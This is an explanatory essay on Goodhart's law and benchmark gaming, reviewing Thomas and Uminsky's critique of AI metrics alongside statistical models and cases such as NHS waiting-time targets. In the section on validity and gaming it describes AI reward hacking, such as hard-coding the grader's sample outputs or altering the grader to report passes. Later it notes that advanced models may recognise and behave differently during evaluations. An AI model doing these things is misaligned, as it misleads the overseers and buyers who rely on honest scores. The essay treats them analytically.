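# Benchmark gaming and the validity of AI evaluation metrics, with Thomas and Uminsky's critique

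## How a measure fails once it becomes a target

Developers of artificial intelligence judge their systems largely by scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers, companies and buyers use these scores to compare systems, decide which ones deserve more work and advertise the winners. A score matters only because it stands in for something harder to measure, such as how well a system writes software. Benchmark gaming means raising the score without improving that underlying quality, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. Rachel Thomas and David Uminsky argued in *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) that this weakness is fundamental to the field. The idea behind their argument came from monetary policy in the 1970s.

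### A test with 100 questions

Suppose an organisation writes a test with 100 programming questions, and an AI system has to write a program to answer each one. A grader, which is any program, model or person that decides whether an answer earns credit, scores the answers. Here the grader is a piece of software that runs each program on sample inputs and awards one point if every output matches the expected one. The questions and the one-point rule together make up the benchmark. The organisation also publishes a leaderboard, a public ranking of systems by score, which software companies consult before they choose which system to pay for.

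A score of 80 out of 100 is a metric, a number that people use to judge how well a system is doing. The companies want a system that codes well on their own jobs, none of which appear in the test. They cannot observe that ability in advance, so they use the score as a proxy, a measurable substitute for what they care about. The proxy may work well while nobody's income depends on the ranking, but it may not once developers start to work on the score itself.

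### Where Goodhart's law came from

In the early 1970s central banks began using the money supply to guide policy. They wanted low inflation but could not set it directly, so each bank chose a monetary aggregate (a total such as cash plus certain bank deposits) that had kept a stable relationship with national income, and set a target for it. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, as the British economist Charles Goodhart recounts in *Goodhart's law* (2018). Some weakening was natural in years with an oil shock and a property crash, but Goodhart was struck that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the aggregates the banks had chosen as targets. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, he remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once pressure is put on it for control.

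Goodhart describes the remark as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He sees in it the core of the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that people change their behaviour when the policy that governs them changes. He adds a point missing from that critique, which is that authorities that have set a target want to report success and may ignore manipulation of the result that they notice.

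The American psychologist Donald Campbell stated a similar law in the same decade, about social indicators such as crime rates and school test results. The more people use an indicator to make decisions, the more "subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, note that Campbell's version arguably came first. It is also broader, because Campbell held that the process gets worse as well as the indicator. In one of his examples, a school programme in Texarkana paid outside contractors according to pupils' gains on an achievement test, and the contractors taught the answers to items on the final test.

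The sentence that most people now quote as Goodhart's law was written by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who revised a version by the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin. Hoskin (1996), in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, gave the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Strathern (1997), writing about the auditing of British universities in *'Improving ratings'*, put it as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was examination grades. The more everyone expects a student to get an upper second, the less an upper second distinguishes one student from another.

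Strathern's sentence is blunter than Goodhart's, and it is too strong as a universal claim, because many measures stay useful when they are used as targets. To tell when they do, we need to know why measures fail.

### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms of failure, which often occur together. They call the true goal G and the metric M. A decision-maker who cannot observe G keeps only the candidates whose M passes some threshold. In the coding test, G is coding ability, M is the score, and the decision-maker is a software company reading the leaderboard.

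Regressional Goodhart needs nothing more than an imperfect score. Part of any score is ability and part is error, for instance luck in which questions came up, so a company that picks the highest score picks partly for luck. Suppose that ability and error are independent normal variables, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the score is their sum. A system scores 3. Ability and error have identical distributions and must add up to 3, so the expected value of each is 1.5. The general formula for independent normal variables with mean 0 is

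expected ability = score × Var(ability) / (Var(ability) + Var(error)),

which here gives 3 × 1/2. Put in points, with an average score of 50 and a unit of 10 points, a system that scores 80 has an expected true level of 65. If the error is fresh luck each time, 65 is also what its developer should expect on a new set of questions.

An error of 10 points is large for a 100-question test. If a system can solve half of all such questions, its score on a random 100 will vary with a standard deviation of 5 points. With that smaller error, the formula multiplies by 0.8 instead of 0.5, and the expected level behind a score of 80 is 74. Adding questions shrinks this part of the gap further, but some gap remains as long as the metric is inexact.

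Regressional Goodhart is the mildest of the four mechanisms. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of AI agents, calls it the easiest to beat: "just use Bayes", which means marking the score down with the formula. The ranking also stays the same if every score has the same error variance, but it can flip if the variances differ. For example, a score of 3 with an error variance of 3 implies an expected ability of 0.75, which is lower than the 1 implied by a score of 2 with an error variance of 1.

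Extremal Goodhart occurs when scores move outside the range in which anyone has checked them against ability. Suppose that 5 of the 100 questions have wrong expected outputs. This hardly matters for systems that score between 20 and 70. But a flawless programmer would score 95, and a system can score higher only by reproducing mistakes in the answer key. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a change of regime, and compare it to a wind gauge that reads too low above the speeds it was built for. Extremal failure can also occur because a rule of thumb was always too simple. Scores on short questions may predict success on large software projects quite well among weak systems, which fail at both, but badly among strong ones. *Embedded Agency* compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, and describes the extremal kind as harder to anticipate because the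 change is sharp.

In both of these cases the company only chooses among systems that already exist. Causal Goodhart arises when someone intervenes. Suppose the grader accepts only programs in a particular layout. Able systems tend to follow the layout, so ability raises the score partly through it. A developer who trains a system only on the layout may raise its score from 60 to 70 without improving its programming. Even a developer who understands the whole causal structure may break the relationship between ability and score by acting on it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of windmills, which are built because the wind is fast but then slow it down.

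*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a version of this failure in language models. Developers often train language models against a reward model, a second model that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. Suppose longer answers tend to be better, but only because informative answers are both long and good. The reward model may then learn to score answers higher for being long, and training against it would produce longer answers of no higher quality.

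Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with its own aims. For example, the developer of a coding system wants sales, knows that buyers read the leaderboard, and may pay someone for a copy of the benchmark questions. The standard illustration is the cobra effect, named after a possibly untrue story in which British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

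Manheim and Garrabrant also model an agent that exploits the error in somebody else's metric without cheating outright. For example, a developer might want its coding system to favour the developer's own paid software libraries, and might make sure that the most biased versions are also the ones whose scores are inflated by luck. Buyers who keep the high scorers would then select a disproportionate number of biased systems, even if bias and score don't correlate across all systems. AI systems could in principle exploit a metric this way themselves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* judged in 2022 that the models in its experiments were too weak for adversarial strategies, and warned that its results might not carry over to models strong enough to use them.

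### When more selection does harm

With normal errors, a higher score still means higher expected ability, so the top-scoring system is still the best choice for a buyer, though it will probably be less able than its score suggests. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out when this stops being true. They use the same sum, M = G + ξ, where ξ is the error, and for most of their results they assume that the error is independent of the goal. They select the top fraction of candidates by M and track how the correlation between M and G among those selected changes as the fraction shrinks. If the correlation falls to about zero, further selection is useless, and they call this a weak Goodhart's law. In the strong form, the correlation becomes negative and further selection does harm.

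The form that appears depends on the tails of the error, meaning how quickly larger errors become less likely. Normally distributed errors have light tails, so an error of ten standard deviations practically never happens. Under a power law, the probability falls only as a power of the error's size, so enormous errors are rare but do occur.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that when the goal and the error are both normally distributed, raising the selection threshold makes the correlation between measure and goal among the candidates that pass go to zero extremely slowly, while the expected goal keeps rising. If the error is exponential and the goal is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the expected goal rises with the threshold up to a point and then stays constant. If the error follows a power law instead, the expected goal rises and then falls back to what it would be without selection.

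The reason for the reversal is that bad candidates who clear a high bar must have had a huge error, and under a power law huge errors tend to overshoot. For a power law with exponent β, a candidate of quality g that clears a bar m has an expected score of

m + (m − g) / (β − 2).

With β = 3.5 and a bar of 2, the best possible candidates (g = 1) that clear the bar score 2.67 on average, while worthless ones (g = 0) that clear it average 3.33. Few worthless candidates clear the bar, but those that do outscore the good ones on average, and a higher bar favours them.

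Errors in a score on a 100-question test are bounded, but the same thing can happen on a small scale. If, for example, 1,000 systems have scores accurate to within a few points, except for five of average ability that have memorised the answers and score 100, a buyer who shortlists the top 100 gets 95 strong systems and five average ones. Narrowing the shortlist to the top five leaves only the memorisers.

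When the goal has a fixed range and the error has a heavy tail, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that selecting by the metric can backfire if the fraction selected is below √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between metric and goal in the whole pool. At a correlation of 0.9, the strictest safe cut is the top 49 per cent, and at 0.99 it is the top 14 per cent. Safely selecting the top 1 per cent requires a correlation of 0.99995. Under their rough rule for normal errors, however, a correlation of 0.99 would leave the metric informative down to about the best candidate in 50 billion. So a high correlation between a benchmark and real performance across all systems reveals little about the top few unless one also knows how the errors are distributed.

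A metric can still be useful when its errors are heavy-tailed. If the goal also follows a power law and has a heavier tail than the errors, extreme scores mostly reflect extreme quality, and the metric works very well for the highest scores.

The independence assumption matters more. Without it, El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which selecting on the metric lowers the expected value of the goal without limit, even though the error averages zero at every level of quality. They also simulated a simple recommender system whose designers underestimate how far past recommendations shift a user's tastes. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the metric and the true goal had a correlation of 0.8, but the algorithm with the best metric scored only 986 on the goal, compared with 56,539 for the best algorithm available. They present this result as only suggestive, which is fair for a toy model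 with hand-picked settings.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the goal and the measurement error are independent, and find that the effect of the error's tail is then more complicated. They find that dependence changes little when the variables are normal. They then consider a goal that is usually modest and an error with a heavy tail, linked so that low quality goes with large errors. In this case, strict selection pushes the goal down to its minimum, and the goal falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. Doubling the selection threshold cuts the expected goal to a quarter in one version and to a sixteenth in another with a lighter tail. Such links seem likely in AI testing, where a developer with a weak system has the most to gain from an inflated score.

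The 2025 paper also redefines "strong" to mean that the goal falls to its minimum, and "weak" to mean that it stays below its maximum. It adds a category, "benign", for cases where the correlation fades but the goal still rises. The system that scored 3 and deserved 1.5 belongs to a benign case. The power-law reversal, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang called strong, now counts as weak because quality only falls back to the average.

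Both papers describe selection from a pool in which nobody reacts to the metric, so the theorems don't cover adversaries. Neither paper measures the tails of a real benchmark, which Majka and El-Mhamdi leave to future work. The theorems therefore establish only how selection behaves if the errors take an assumed form.

### Validity, contamination, overfitting and gaming

The mathematics starts from a score that tracks ability to begin with. Whether it does is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a score supports the claim people make about the construct, which is the quality the test should measure (here, coding ability). In *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale*, Diaz and Madaio (2024) define the construct as a system's true performance for a particular population and task, which nobody can observe directly. For example, writing time, the number of edits and the number of accepted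 suggestions are all proxies for the usefulness of a tool that suggests text as people type, and they may disagree. On this view, validity depends on the claim, so the same coding score may support a claim about students' homework but not one about maintaining a bank's payment system.

A score of 80 can turn out to mean less than it seemed to for four different reasons, though people often call all of them "gaming".

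The test may be badly designed. If all 100 questions ask for short, self-contained functions but buyers need a system that can repair large old programs, a system can score 80 honestly, score 80 again on new questions of the same kind, and still be of little use to them. This failure of construct validity is present from the day the organisation publishes the test, even if nobody targets the score.

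Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It often happens by accident, because developers train language models on text gathered in bulk from the web, where people post test questions. The model may then recall an answer that the test-makers assumed it would have to work out. A model that does this scores lower on new questions of equal difficulty.

Overfitting to a test set can produce a similar drop even if the model never trained on the test questions. It means choosing or tuning systems on the same test so often that their scores no longer hold on fresh tasks of the same kind. Suppose a developer builds 100 versions of a system, each able to solve 60 per cent of all such questions. On this test their scores will scatter around 60 with a standard deviation of about 5 points. If their errors are independent, the best version will score about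 72. The developer keeps that version, and it scores about 60 on fresh questions. This is a pure case of regressional Goodhart, because the versions do not differ in ability and the whole gain is error.

Deliberate gaming differs from contamination and overfitting in what people know and intend. A developer who trains on leaked questions to climb the leaderboard ends up with the same contaminated model as one who included them by mistake, and no one can tell from the score alone whether the contamination was deliberate. This is a reason to define gaming in general by its effect on the score and to treat intent as a separate question that needs its own evidence.

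An AI system can also game the measure itself. In reward hacking, the system earns the score without doing the intended task. In the coding test, it might write a program that recognises the grader's sample inputs and prints the expected outputs, or it might alter the grader to report a pass every time. This can happen without the developer wanting it or knowing about it, because training that rewards points will reinforce whatever earns them. A fresh set of questions would expose a contaminated or overfitted score, but a system that can rewrite the grader will get full marks on the new questions as well.

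## Thomas and Uminsky's argument about metrics

Rachel Thomas first argued that Goodhart's law is a special problem for AI in September 2019. She made the argument for general readers in *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI* (Thomas, 2019), an essay on the website of fast.ai, a group she had co-founded to teach deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) through free online courses. Thomas and David Uminsky both trained as mathematicians, and both worked at the University of San Francisco at the time.

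A month later, Thomas gave a talk on the same theme at a Stanford workshop about measuring AI. According to the summary in *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020), the proxies that worried her included AI benchmarks, citation counts as a proxy for a paper's influence, and student numbers as a proxy for what students learned.

Thomas and Uminsky's 2020 preprint is a longer, more academic version of Thomas's essay. It adds a formal definition of a metric, a case about waiting-time targets in English hospitals, and a framework of three remedies, all of which Thomas had already suggested at the end of the essay. The journal version, *Reliance on metrics is a fundamental challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2022), came out in *Patterns* in May 2022 and gives four remedies. The new one is external algorithmic audits, in which people outside the organisation examine what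 its system does.

The title changed too. In the essay and preprint titles, the problem was metrics. The journal title changed this to reliance on metrics, which is closer to what Thomas had meant from the start. "I am not opposed to metrics," she wrote in 2019. She was alarmed by the harm that follows when people give them too much weight.

### The argument in steps

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs roughly as follows.

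1. Most current AI approaches work by optimising a metric.
2. A metric is usually a proxy for something that people care about more.
3. When a proxy carries a lot of power, people game it, and whoever optimises it neglects things that take a long time to show up in the numbers.
4. AI is unusually good at optimising.
5. Therefore AI heightens a danger that organisations already faced.

Thomas and Uminsky support these steps with cases, which they group under four principles.

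The essay's first principle is "We can't measure the things that matter most." Thomas's example comes from a study of which entries in patients' electronic records best predicted a future stroke. Several of the strongest predictors made no medical sense, among them accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies. The researchers had only billing codes for strokes, not data on the physical events, and a patient receives such a code only after seeing a doctor, getting the right tests and having someone enter the result. People who get this care for a stroke also tend to get it for a breast lump, so the model had largely learned to identify heavy users of health care. Anyone who relied on it could have overlooked people at high risk who had no insurance or could not take time off work.

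Nobody gamed the metric in the stroke study, since the patients did not know about the model and the researchers were trying to find its flaws. The case therefore supports the premise that metrics are proxies, but it is not evidence of what people do to a proxy under pressure. The second principle, "Metrics can, and will, be gamed", addresses that. Thomas illustrates it with YouTube recommendations, software that gives high marks to gibberish essays, and American schoolteachers.

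As education policy in the United States made pupils' test scores the main measure of teachers, teachers and principals in Georgia, Texas, Virginia and several other states altered the results. The cheating also hurt colleagues who did not cheat. Suppose a class averages 50 at the end of one year, but its teacher changes answers to raise the reported average to 60. If the next teacher honestly brings the class to 54, the record shows a six-point loss even though the pupils gained four points. Thomas and Uminsky cite a 2012 *Washington Post* story about Sarah Wysocki, a teacher in Washington DC. Her evaluators praised her lessons, but the city dismissed her over her pupils' scores. She suspected that someone had inflated some of those pupils' scores before they joined her class.

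The third principle is that metrics tend to overemphasise short-term concerns, because clicks and quarterly earnings are easier to count than trust. Wells Fargo, an American bank, wanted lasting relationships with its customers and measured them by cross-selling, the sale of further products to existing customers. Managers pressed employees hard to raise the number. Employees responded by opening 3.5 million fraudulent deposit and credit card accounts without customers' consent, which raised the number but damaged the relationships it was supposed to measure.

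The fourth principle concerns where the data come from. Technology companies treat clicks and viewing time as evidence of what users prefer, but they collect it on sites they have designed to be addictive, often with dark patterns (interface tricks that steer people towards choices they would not otherwise make). Thomas borrows the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci's comparison to an automated school cafeteria that keeps serving children more sweet, salty and fatty food because they like it. The cafeteria's records would show accurately what the children ate, but not what they would have chosen from a better menu. Because the company that reads the metric has also shaped the behaviour it records, more data of the same kind will not correct the error, as it might if the metric were only a noisy proxy.

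### Systems made of people and software

Thomas and Uminsky limit themselves to systems in which human and algorithmic behaviour mix. They acknowledge the research on reward hacking but leave it aside. They are interested in what happens when, for example, a recommendation algorithm, the people who upload videos and the people who watch them all respond to one another.

AI plays different roles in Thomas and Uminsky's cases. On YouTube, an algorithm does the optimising. In essay scoring and teacher ratings, software produces the number and people optimise for it. The failure at Wells Fargo could have happened without computers. The cases are therefore stronger evidence that the danger of optimising metrics is older than AI than that AI makes it worse.

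It is still defensible to treat a bank and an algorithm as instances of one problem. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* develops the parallel in detail. The designer of an AI system writes an objective function, a formula that turns each possible outcome into a single number, and the system picks whatever makes that number largest. In a competitive society, firms or scientists likewise survive according to a number such as profit or publications, so competition plays the role of optimisation. On this view, the problems that arise when engineers optimise a proxy should all have counterparts in institutions. One difference is that a bank employee who opens a fake account knows what the bank really wanted, whereas an algorithm that promotes a conspiracy video may not represent the viewer's interests at all.

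AI adds to the problem partly through scale. Software can test far more ways to raise a number than a sales team can, without the fatigue or shame that might stop a person. AI may also make cheating easier for people. *Measuring What Matters in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey of metrics used to judge research software, describes superficial tests that make code look well checked and automated replies that make a project look active. It presents these as plausible ways to game the metrics, not as measured effects.

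*AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026) points to two further differences. Whole development pipelines are now organised around benchmark suites and safety audits, and there is direct evidence that the most advanced models can notice when they are being evaluated and work out what the evaluation is for. The algorithms Thomas and Uminsky discuss optimised a number without recognising that it was a test. A model that can recognise a test may behave differently during it, which makes it more like the teacher or the bank employee, who know they are being measured.

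For benchmarks, the first premise, that current AI optimises metrics, describes the field's habits at least as well as its algorithms. Developers train a language model largely to predict the next word, and usually do not train it directly on the benchmark score they later advertise. The pressure on that score comes mostly from people, who choose which versions to keep and which methods to publish. Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, note that researchers can game a metric this way unintentionally, by pursuing the best published result. They read 200 papers from leading conferences on language, computer vision and medical imaging and found that nearly all reported a model evaluation. Most gave a single figure per metric without error bars, and few showed examples of what the model did or analysed its mistakes.

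### The remedies as the authors state them

Thomas and Uminsky's first remedy is to use a slate of metrics, which should give "a fuller and more nuanced picture" than one number. Thomas warns against combining them into a single score. In her example of diversity at technology companies, the rate at which a company hires people from underrepresented groups means little if they soon leave. It would also help to know how many are promoted, how many stay, how much of the company they own and how many harassment victims have signed nondisclosure agreements.

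The second remedy in the 2022 list is external algorithmic audits, and the third is to combine metrics with qualitative accounts, such as interviews with users or first-hand reports from employees. For the third, Thomas relies on an argument by Chris Wiggins, the chief data scientist of the *New York Times*, that nobody can know in advance everything users of a product will experience, or which numbers would capture it. The preprint also recommends documenting models' intended uses, assumptions and caveats in writing.

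The last remedy is to involve a range of stakeholders, "including those who will be most impacted", while the metrics are still being designed. Thomas thinks most teachers could have foreseen what would happen if schools judged them mainly on test scores. The preprint also includes an argument about incentives from the writer Tom Slee. An algorithm that ranks people or their work stays accurate only if rules limit how people may respond to it, but the company that owns the algorithm may profit from rules that leave it open to abuse. Outsiders without that financial interest may therefore write better rules.

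Consultation can itself become a number to report. In her Stanford talk, Thomas described a workshop that Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, held with Indigenous people about one of its projects. The participants made 14 recommendations. The company's 1,500-page final report included none of them, though it mentioned the consultation many times.

The journal abstract calls the framework "evidence-based". The cases are evidence of the harm, but showing whether the remedies reduce it requires separate trials and comparisons.

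### Cases chosen because they failed

Thomas and Uminsky picked their cases to illustrate failure. These cases can show how metrics sometimes do serious damage, but not how often. Estimating the frequency would require knowing how many targets worked tolerably well and went unreported.

Economists later studied Washington's whole teacher evaluation system, not just the dismissals that drew attention. The system, called IMPACT, started in 2009. It combined classroom observations with other measures and, for teachers whose pupils sat annual tests, included gains in those pupils' scores. Teachers with a low rating could lose their jobs if the next year's rating was no better. In *Incentives, Selection, and Teacher Performance* (2015), Thomas Dee and James Wyckoff compared teachers whose ratings fell just below the threshold for this threat with those just above it. The two groups should have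 been nearly identical otherwise, so any later difference between them was probably due to the threat.

Dee and Wyckoff found that the threat raised voluntary departures among these low-rated teachers by 11 percentage points, an increase of more than half. Those who stayed improved by 0.27 standard deviations, measured across teachers. The prospect of a large pay rise led to a similar improvement among highly rated teachers near the threshold for it.

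Dee and Wyckoff measured improvement with the ratings, which were the target, so the improvement may reflect teachers learning to please the observers. In a 2017 study with Melinda Adnot and Veronica Katz, they looked at pupils instead. When low-rated teachers left, achievement in the affected grades rose by 0.21 of a standard deviation in mathematics and 0.14 in reading. These results still come from the city's tests, but the gain followed a change of teacher and would probably not have been so large if the ratings had been picking out teachers at random.

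None of this makes Wysocki's dismissal fair. A rating can be informative on average and still be badly wrong about one person, particularly if a colleague has tampered with the inputs. But "teachers fired by an algorithm" is a poor summary of the scheme as a whole. The scheme also used several measures together, so it resembles Thomas and Uminsky's first remedy at least as much as the reliance on a single metric that they warn about.

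The best reply on Thomas and Uminsky's behalf is that a warning can be justified without a failure rate. They accept in the preprint that it is impossible simply to oppose metrics, and Thomas wrote in 2019 that nobody should throw metrics out altogether. If the claim is that unthinking optimisation can do grave harm, a few cases of grave harm are enough to support it. But this reply does not cover Thomas's claim that gaming is "almost inevitable" for metrics with too much power, because that claim is about frequency.

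The argument also has some theoretical support, which does not depend on chosen cases. *An unethical optimization principle* considers an AI that searches a large set of strategies for the one with the highest return. Suppose, for example, that 1 per cent of the strategies are unethical, that all returns vary normally with a standard deviation of 1, and that the unethical ones return 1 more on average. About 15 per cent of the strategies that beat the ethical average by more than 3 are then unethical, as are more than half of those that beat it by more than 5. The harder the AI searches, the more likely it is to settle on something its owner would reject, however rare such options are.

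The outcome changes if returns have heavy tails. If the chance of exceeding a value falls with the cube of that value, the same advantage raises the unethical share of strategies with returns above 10 from 1 per cent to only about 1.4 per cent. Luck matters much more than the advantage from cheating, much as it mattered more than quality in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's power-law case. The paper therefore advises owners and regulators to sample the returns and check their tails, and to inspect the top strategies by hand, since problems are likely to be concentrated there. All this assumes that cheating raises returns, and how often it does can only be determined empirically.

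Some metrics have reportedly held up. Neuroscientists score artificial neural networks by how well they predict recorded brain activity, and *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) maintains that Goodhart's law has not taken hold in this practice. The largest gains came from general advances in AI, such as networks that engineers had trained to categorise photographs. This is encouraging, but it is a weaker counterexample than it looks because the engineers were not trying to raise the brain score. The score served as a check on models built for another purpose, and Goodhart's law would lead one to expect a metric to hold up under those conditions.

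Literature reviews do not supply the missing rate either. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, reviewed about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 and found gaming among the recurring problems. Their co-author Guillaume Chaslot is the former YouTube engineer whose data Thomas had used in 2019. The team started from well-cited critical papers, followed the citations and kept only work that focused mainly on benchmarks' faults. This is a sensible way to map the criticisms, but it includes only publications that found faults.

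### Unmeasurable, or measured badly

Thomas wrote that many things we care about "can not be measured", and the 2022 abstract calls the quantities behind the proxies "unmeasurable". The stroke example shows only that strokes were measured badly, since doctors can establish whether someone has had one. The researchers used the billing codes they happened to have. Examining a random sample of people, including those who never see a doctor, would have measured strokes much more accurately. Trying to improve the measurement of something unmeasurable, however, would waste money, and the decision would have to rest on judgement.

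Calling a metric "just a proxy" does not settle which of these applies. Thermometers also rely on proxies, such as the expansion of a liquid or the resistance of a wire. People accept these measurements, although a child who wants to stay home from school can still fake a fever by holding the thermometer against a lamp.

Much of the trouble with AI benchmarks seems to come from bad measurement. Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences and judged that very few test capabilities rigorously. It would be premature to conclude from the flaws in existing tests that coding ability or reasoning cannot be measured, since so few people have tried to measure them carefully.

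Thomas and Uminsky have a good answer in the passage they take from Wiggins. No one can list every harm beforehand, even if each could be measured once someone had thought of it. A school system could measure cheating, for example, but only after somebody realized that teachers might cheat. The numbers available when a decision is made therefore always leave out something important, and interviews or complaints may be the only way to learn about it. Their case for qualitative evidence requires only this claim, which is weaker than the claim that some harms cannot be measured. David Manheim, whose earlier work on Goodhart's law they cite, takes a similar position in *Building less-flawed metrics*. He argues that some problems do not suit metrics, but that people should reconsider what numbers are for and how they are used before abandoning them.

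### Metrics as distances

The preprint's formal definition of a metric comes from a textbook of mathematical analysis. There a metric is a distance, a rule d that assigns a number to every pair of points so that

d(p, q) ≥ 0, with d(p, q) = 0 only when p = q,

d(p, q) = d(q, p), and

d(p, r) ≤ d(p, q) + d(q, r).

The last condition means that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Many error functions in machine learning meet only some of these conditions. Squared error breaks the last one, since the squared error between 0 and 2 is 4, while the squared errors from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2. The argument does not depend on these conditions, because the metrics that caused the harm, hours of video watched and accounts opened at a bank, are not distances between two points.

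Later writers on AI evaluation define metrics without geometry. Eriksson and colleagues define a metric as a specification of how to determine the success or failure of a model's outputs. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) defines it as a mathematical function that quantifies some criterion. The paper also makes Thomas and Uminsky's central point, warning that evaluators who confuse the criterion with the metric can no longer ask whether the metric is appropriate.

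The distance definition is still useful when applied to the stroke model. The model minimises the distance between its predictions and the billing records. Even if it predicted every code perfectly, reducing that distance to zero, the distance between the billing records and actual strokes would be unchanged, and the calculation does not include it. The same is true of a benchmark score, which at best measures how far a system's answers are from the answer key.

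### How later work has used the paper

Later writers have mostly cited Thomas and Uminsky for their diagnosis. Manheim, in a 2023 article in the same journal, cites their phrase "fundamental challenge for AI" as evidence that newer fields have not learned an old lesson.

*Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (2022) cites Thomas and Uminsky for the point that a metric is at best a proxy, and for the proposal to use several metrics so that no single one is worth gaming. It adds that finding one suitable metric for a given risk is already hard, and finding several is harder. The metrics may also contradict one another, and a person without expertise will struggle to say which to believe. If one AI system is ahead on accuracy and another on fairness, a company choosing between them still has to weigh the two measures. If it settles on a fixed formula for doing so, suppliers again have a single number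 to aim at.

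## Hospital waiting times and YouTube watch time

Thomas and Uminsky rely most on two cases, English hospitals and YouTube. They take a long list of gaming tactics from a study of the hospitals, and they discuss YouTube under all four of their principles. Later research on the hospitals is much more favorable to the waiting-time target than their account is, and later research on YouTube supports some of their criticisms better than others.

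### Targets and terror

In 2000 the British government promised shorter waits across the National Health Service (NHS) in England. Emergency departments would have to admit, discharge or transfer patients within four hours of arrival. They had to meet this target for 98 per cent of patients by the end of 2004, and the government lowered the threshold to 95 per cent in 2010. From 2001 the Department of Health also published star ratings, which combined about 50 kinds of target into one score for each NHS trust (the body that runs a group of hospitals or an ambulance service). Managers with poor scores risked dismissal. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) called this system "targets and terror" and compared it to Soviet industrial planning.

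Bevan and Hood took three kinds of gaming from Soviet history and looked for them in the NHS. One was the ratchet effect, which occurs when this year's performance sets next year's target. Managers then have a reason to hold back, because doing very well earns them a harder target. A wise Soviet factory director would produce 105 per cent of the plan, but never 125 per cent. Researchers found this pattern in the NHS cost targets of the 1990s.

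In a threshold effect, performance clusters around the target. Organisations below the target try harder, but those above it gain nothing from exceeding it and can let their standards slip. Ambulance trusts, for example, had to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and they aimed to meet that figure without exceeding it. Some allegedly did this by moving depots from the countryside into towns, which would have left rural patients waiting longer.

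Output distortion means meeting a target at the expense of something unmeasured. An economic model of jobs with unmeasured tasks would predict this. One hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

Some emergency departments cancelled operations and drafted in extra staff for the period in which the government measured their waits. Others kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of dealing with them within four hours, so those ambulances could not answer other calls. A separate target gave hospitals 12 hours to find a bed for anyone they admitted as an emergency, and staff met it by moving trolleys into hallways and counting them as beds. Inspectors also found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected"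 recorded response times to bring them under eight minutes.

Thomas and Uminsky quote the study's most striking numbers, which are for 2002/03. Officially, 90 per cent of emergency patients got through within four hours, but only 69 per cent of patients said so when surveyed. The official figure is a level that 139 of 158 trusts reached, not a national average. Bevan and Hood also give figures for 2004/05, which Thomas and Uminsky leave out. By then the official level was 96 per cent and the patients' figure was 77 per cent. The gap was nearly as wide as before, so the official numbers probably still overstated the hospitals' performance. But the share of patients who reported a wait of under four hours had risen by eight percentage points, and hospitals could not have achieved that by altering their records.

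Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland did not publish star ratings or punish managers for missing targets, so they offer a comparison with England. According to official figures for March 2003, practically nobody in England had waited more than 12 months for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10 per cent of waiting patients in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland. Spot checks at 41 English trusts had found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three, but it would take a great deal of misreporting to create a difference that large.

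Bevan and Hood concluded in 2006 that nobody knew how much of the improvement was real, because nobody systematically audited the data. They suggested that central government may have preferred not to check, which is close to what Goodhart wrote about authorities that want to report success. They proposed keeping targets but auditing the data properly, adding some randomness to how and when inspectors check, and making more visits in person. Bevan took a firmer view in a 2009 *British Medical Journal* debate, *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* He answered no, and argued that the targets had brought real improvements in care.

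### Deaths on either side of the four-hour line

Neither position rested on direct evidence of how the four-hour target affected patients' health. That effect is hard to measure because the government imposed the target on every hospital at once and no systematic records of waits exist from before. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, used the distortion the target caused to estimate it. Their data covered 24.7 million visits to 184 emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. At the time, a hospital that missed the target in a given week paid a fine of about $300 for each patient who stayed too long, but earned only about $140 for treating an average patient.

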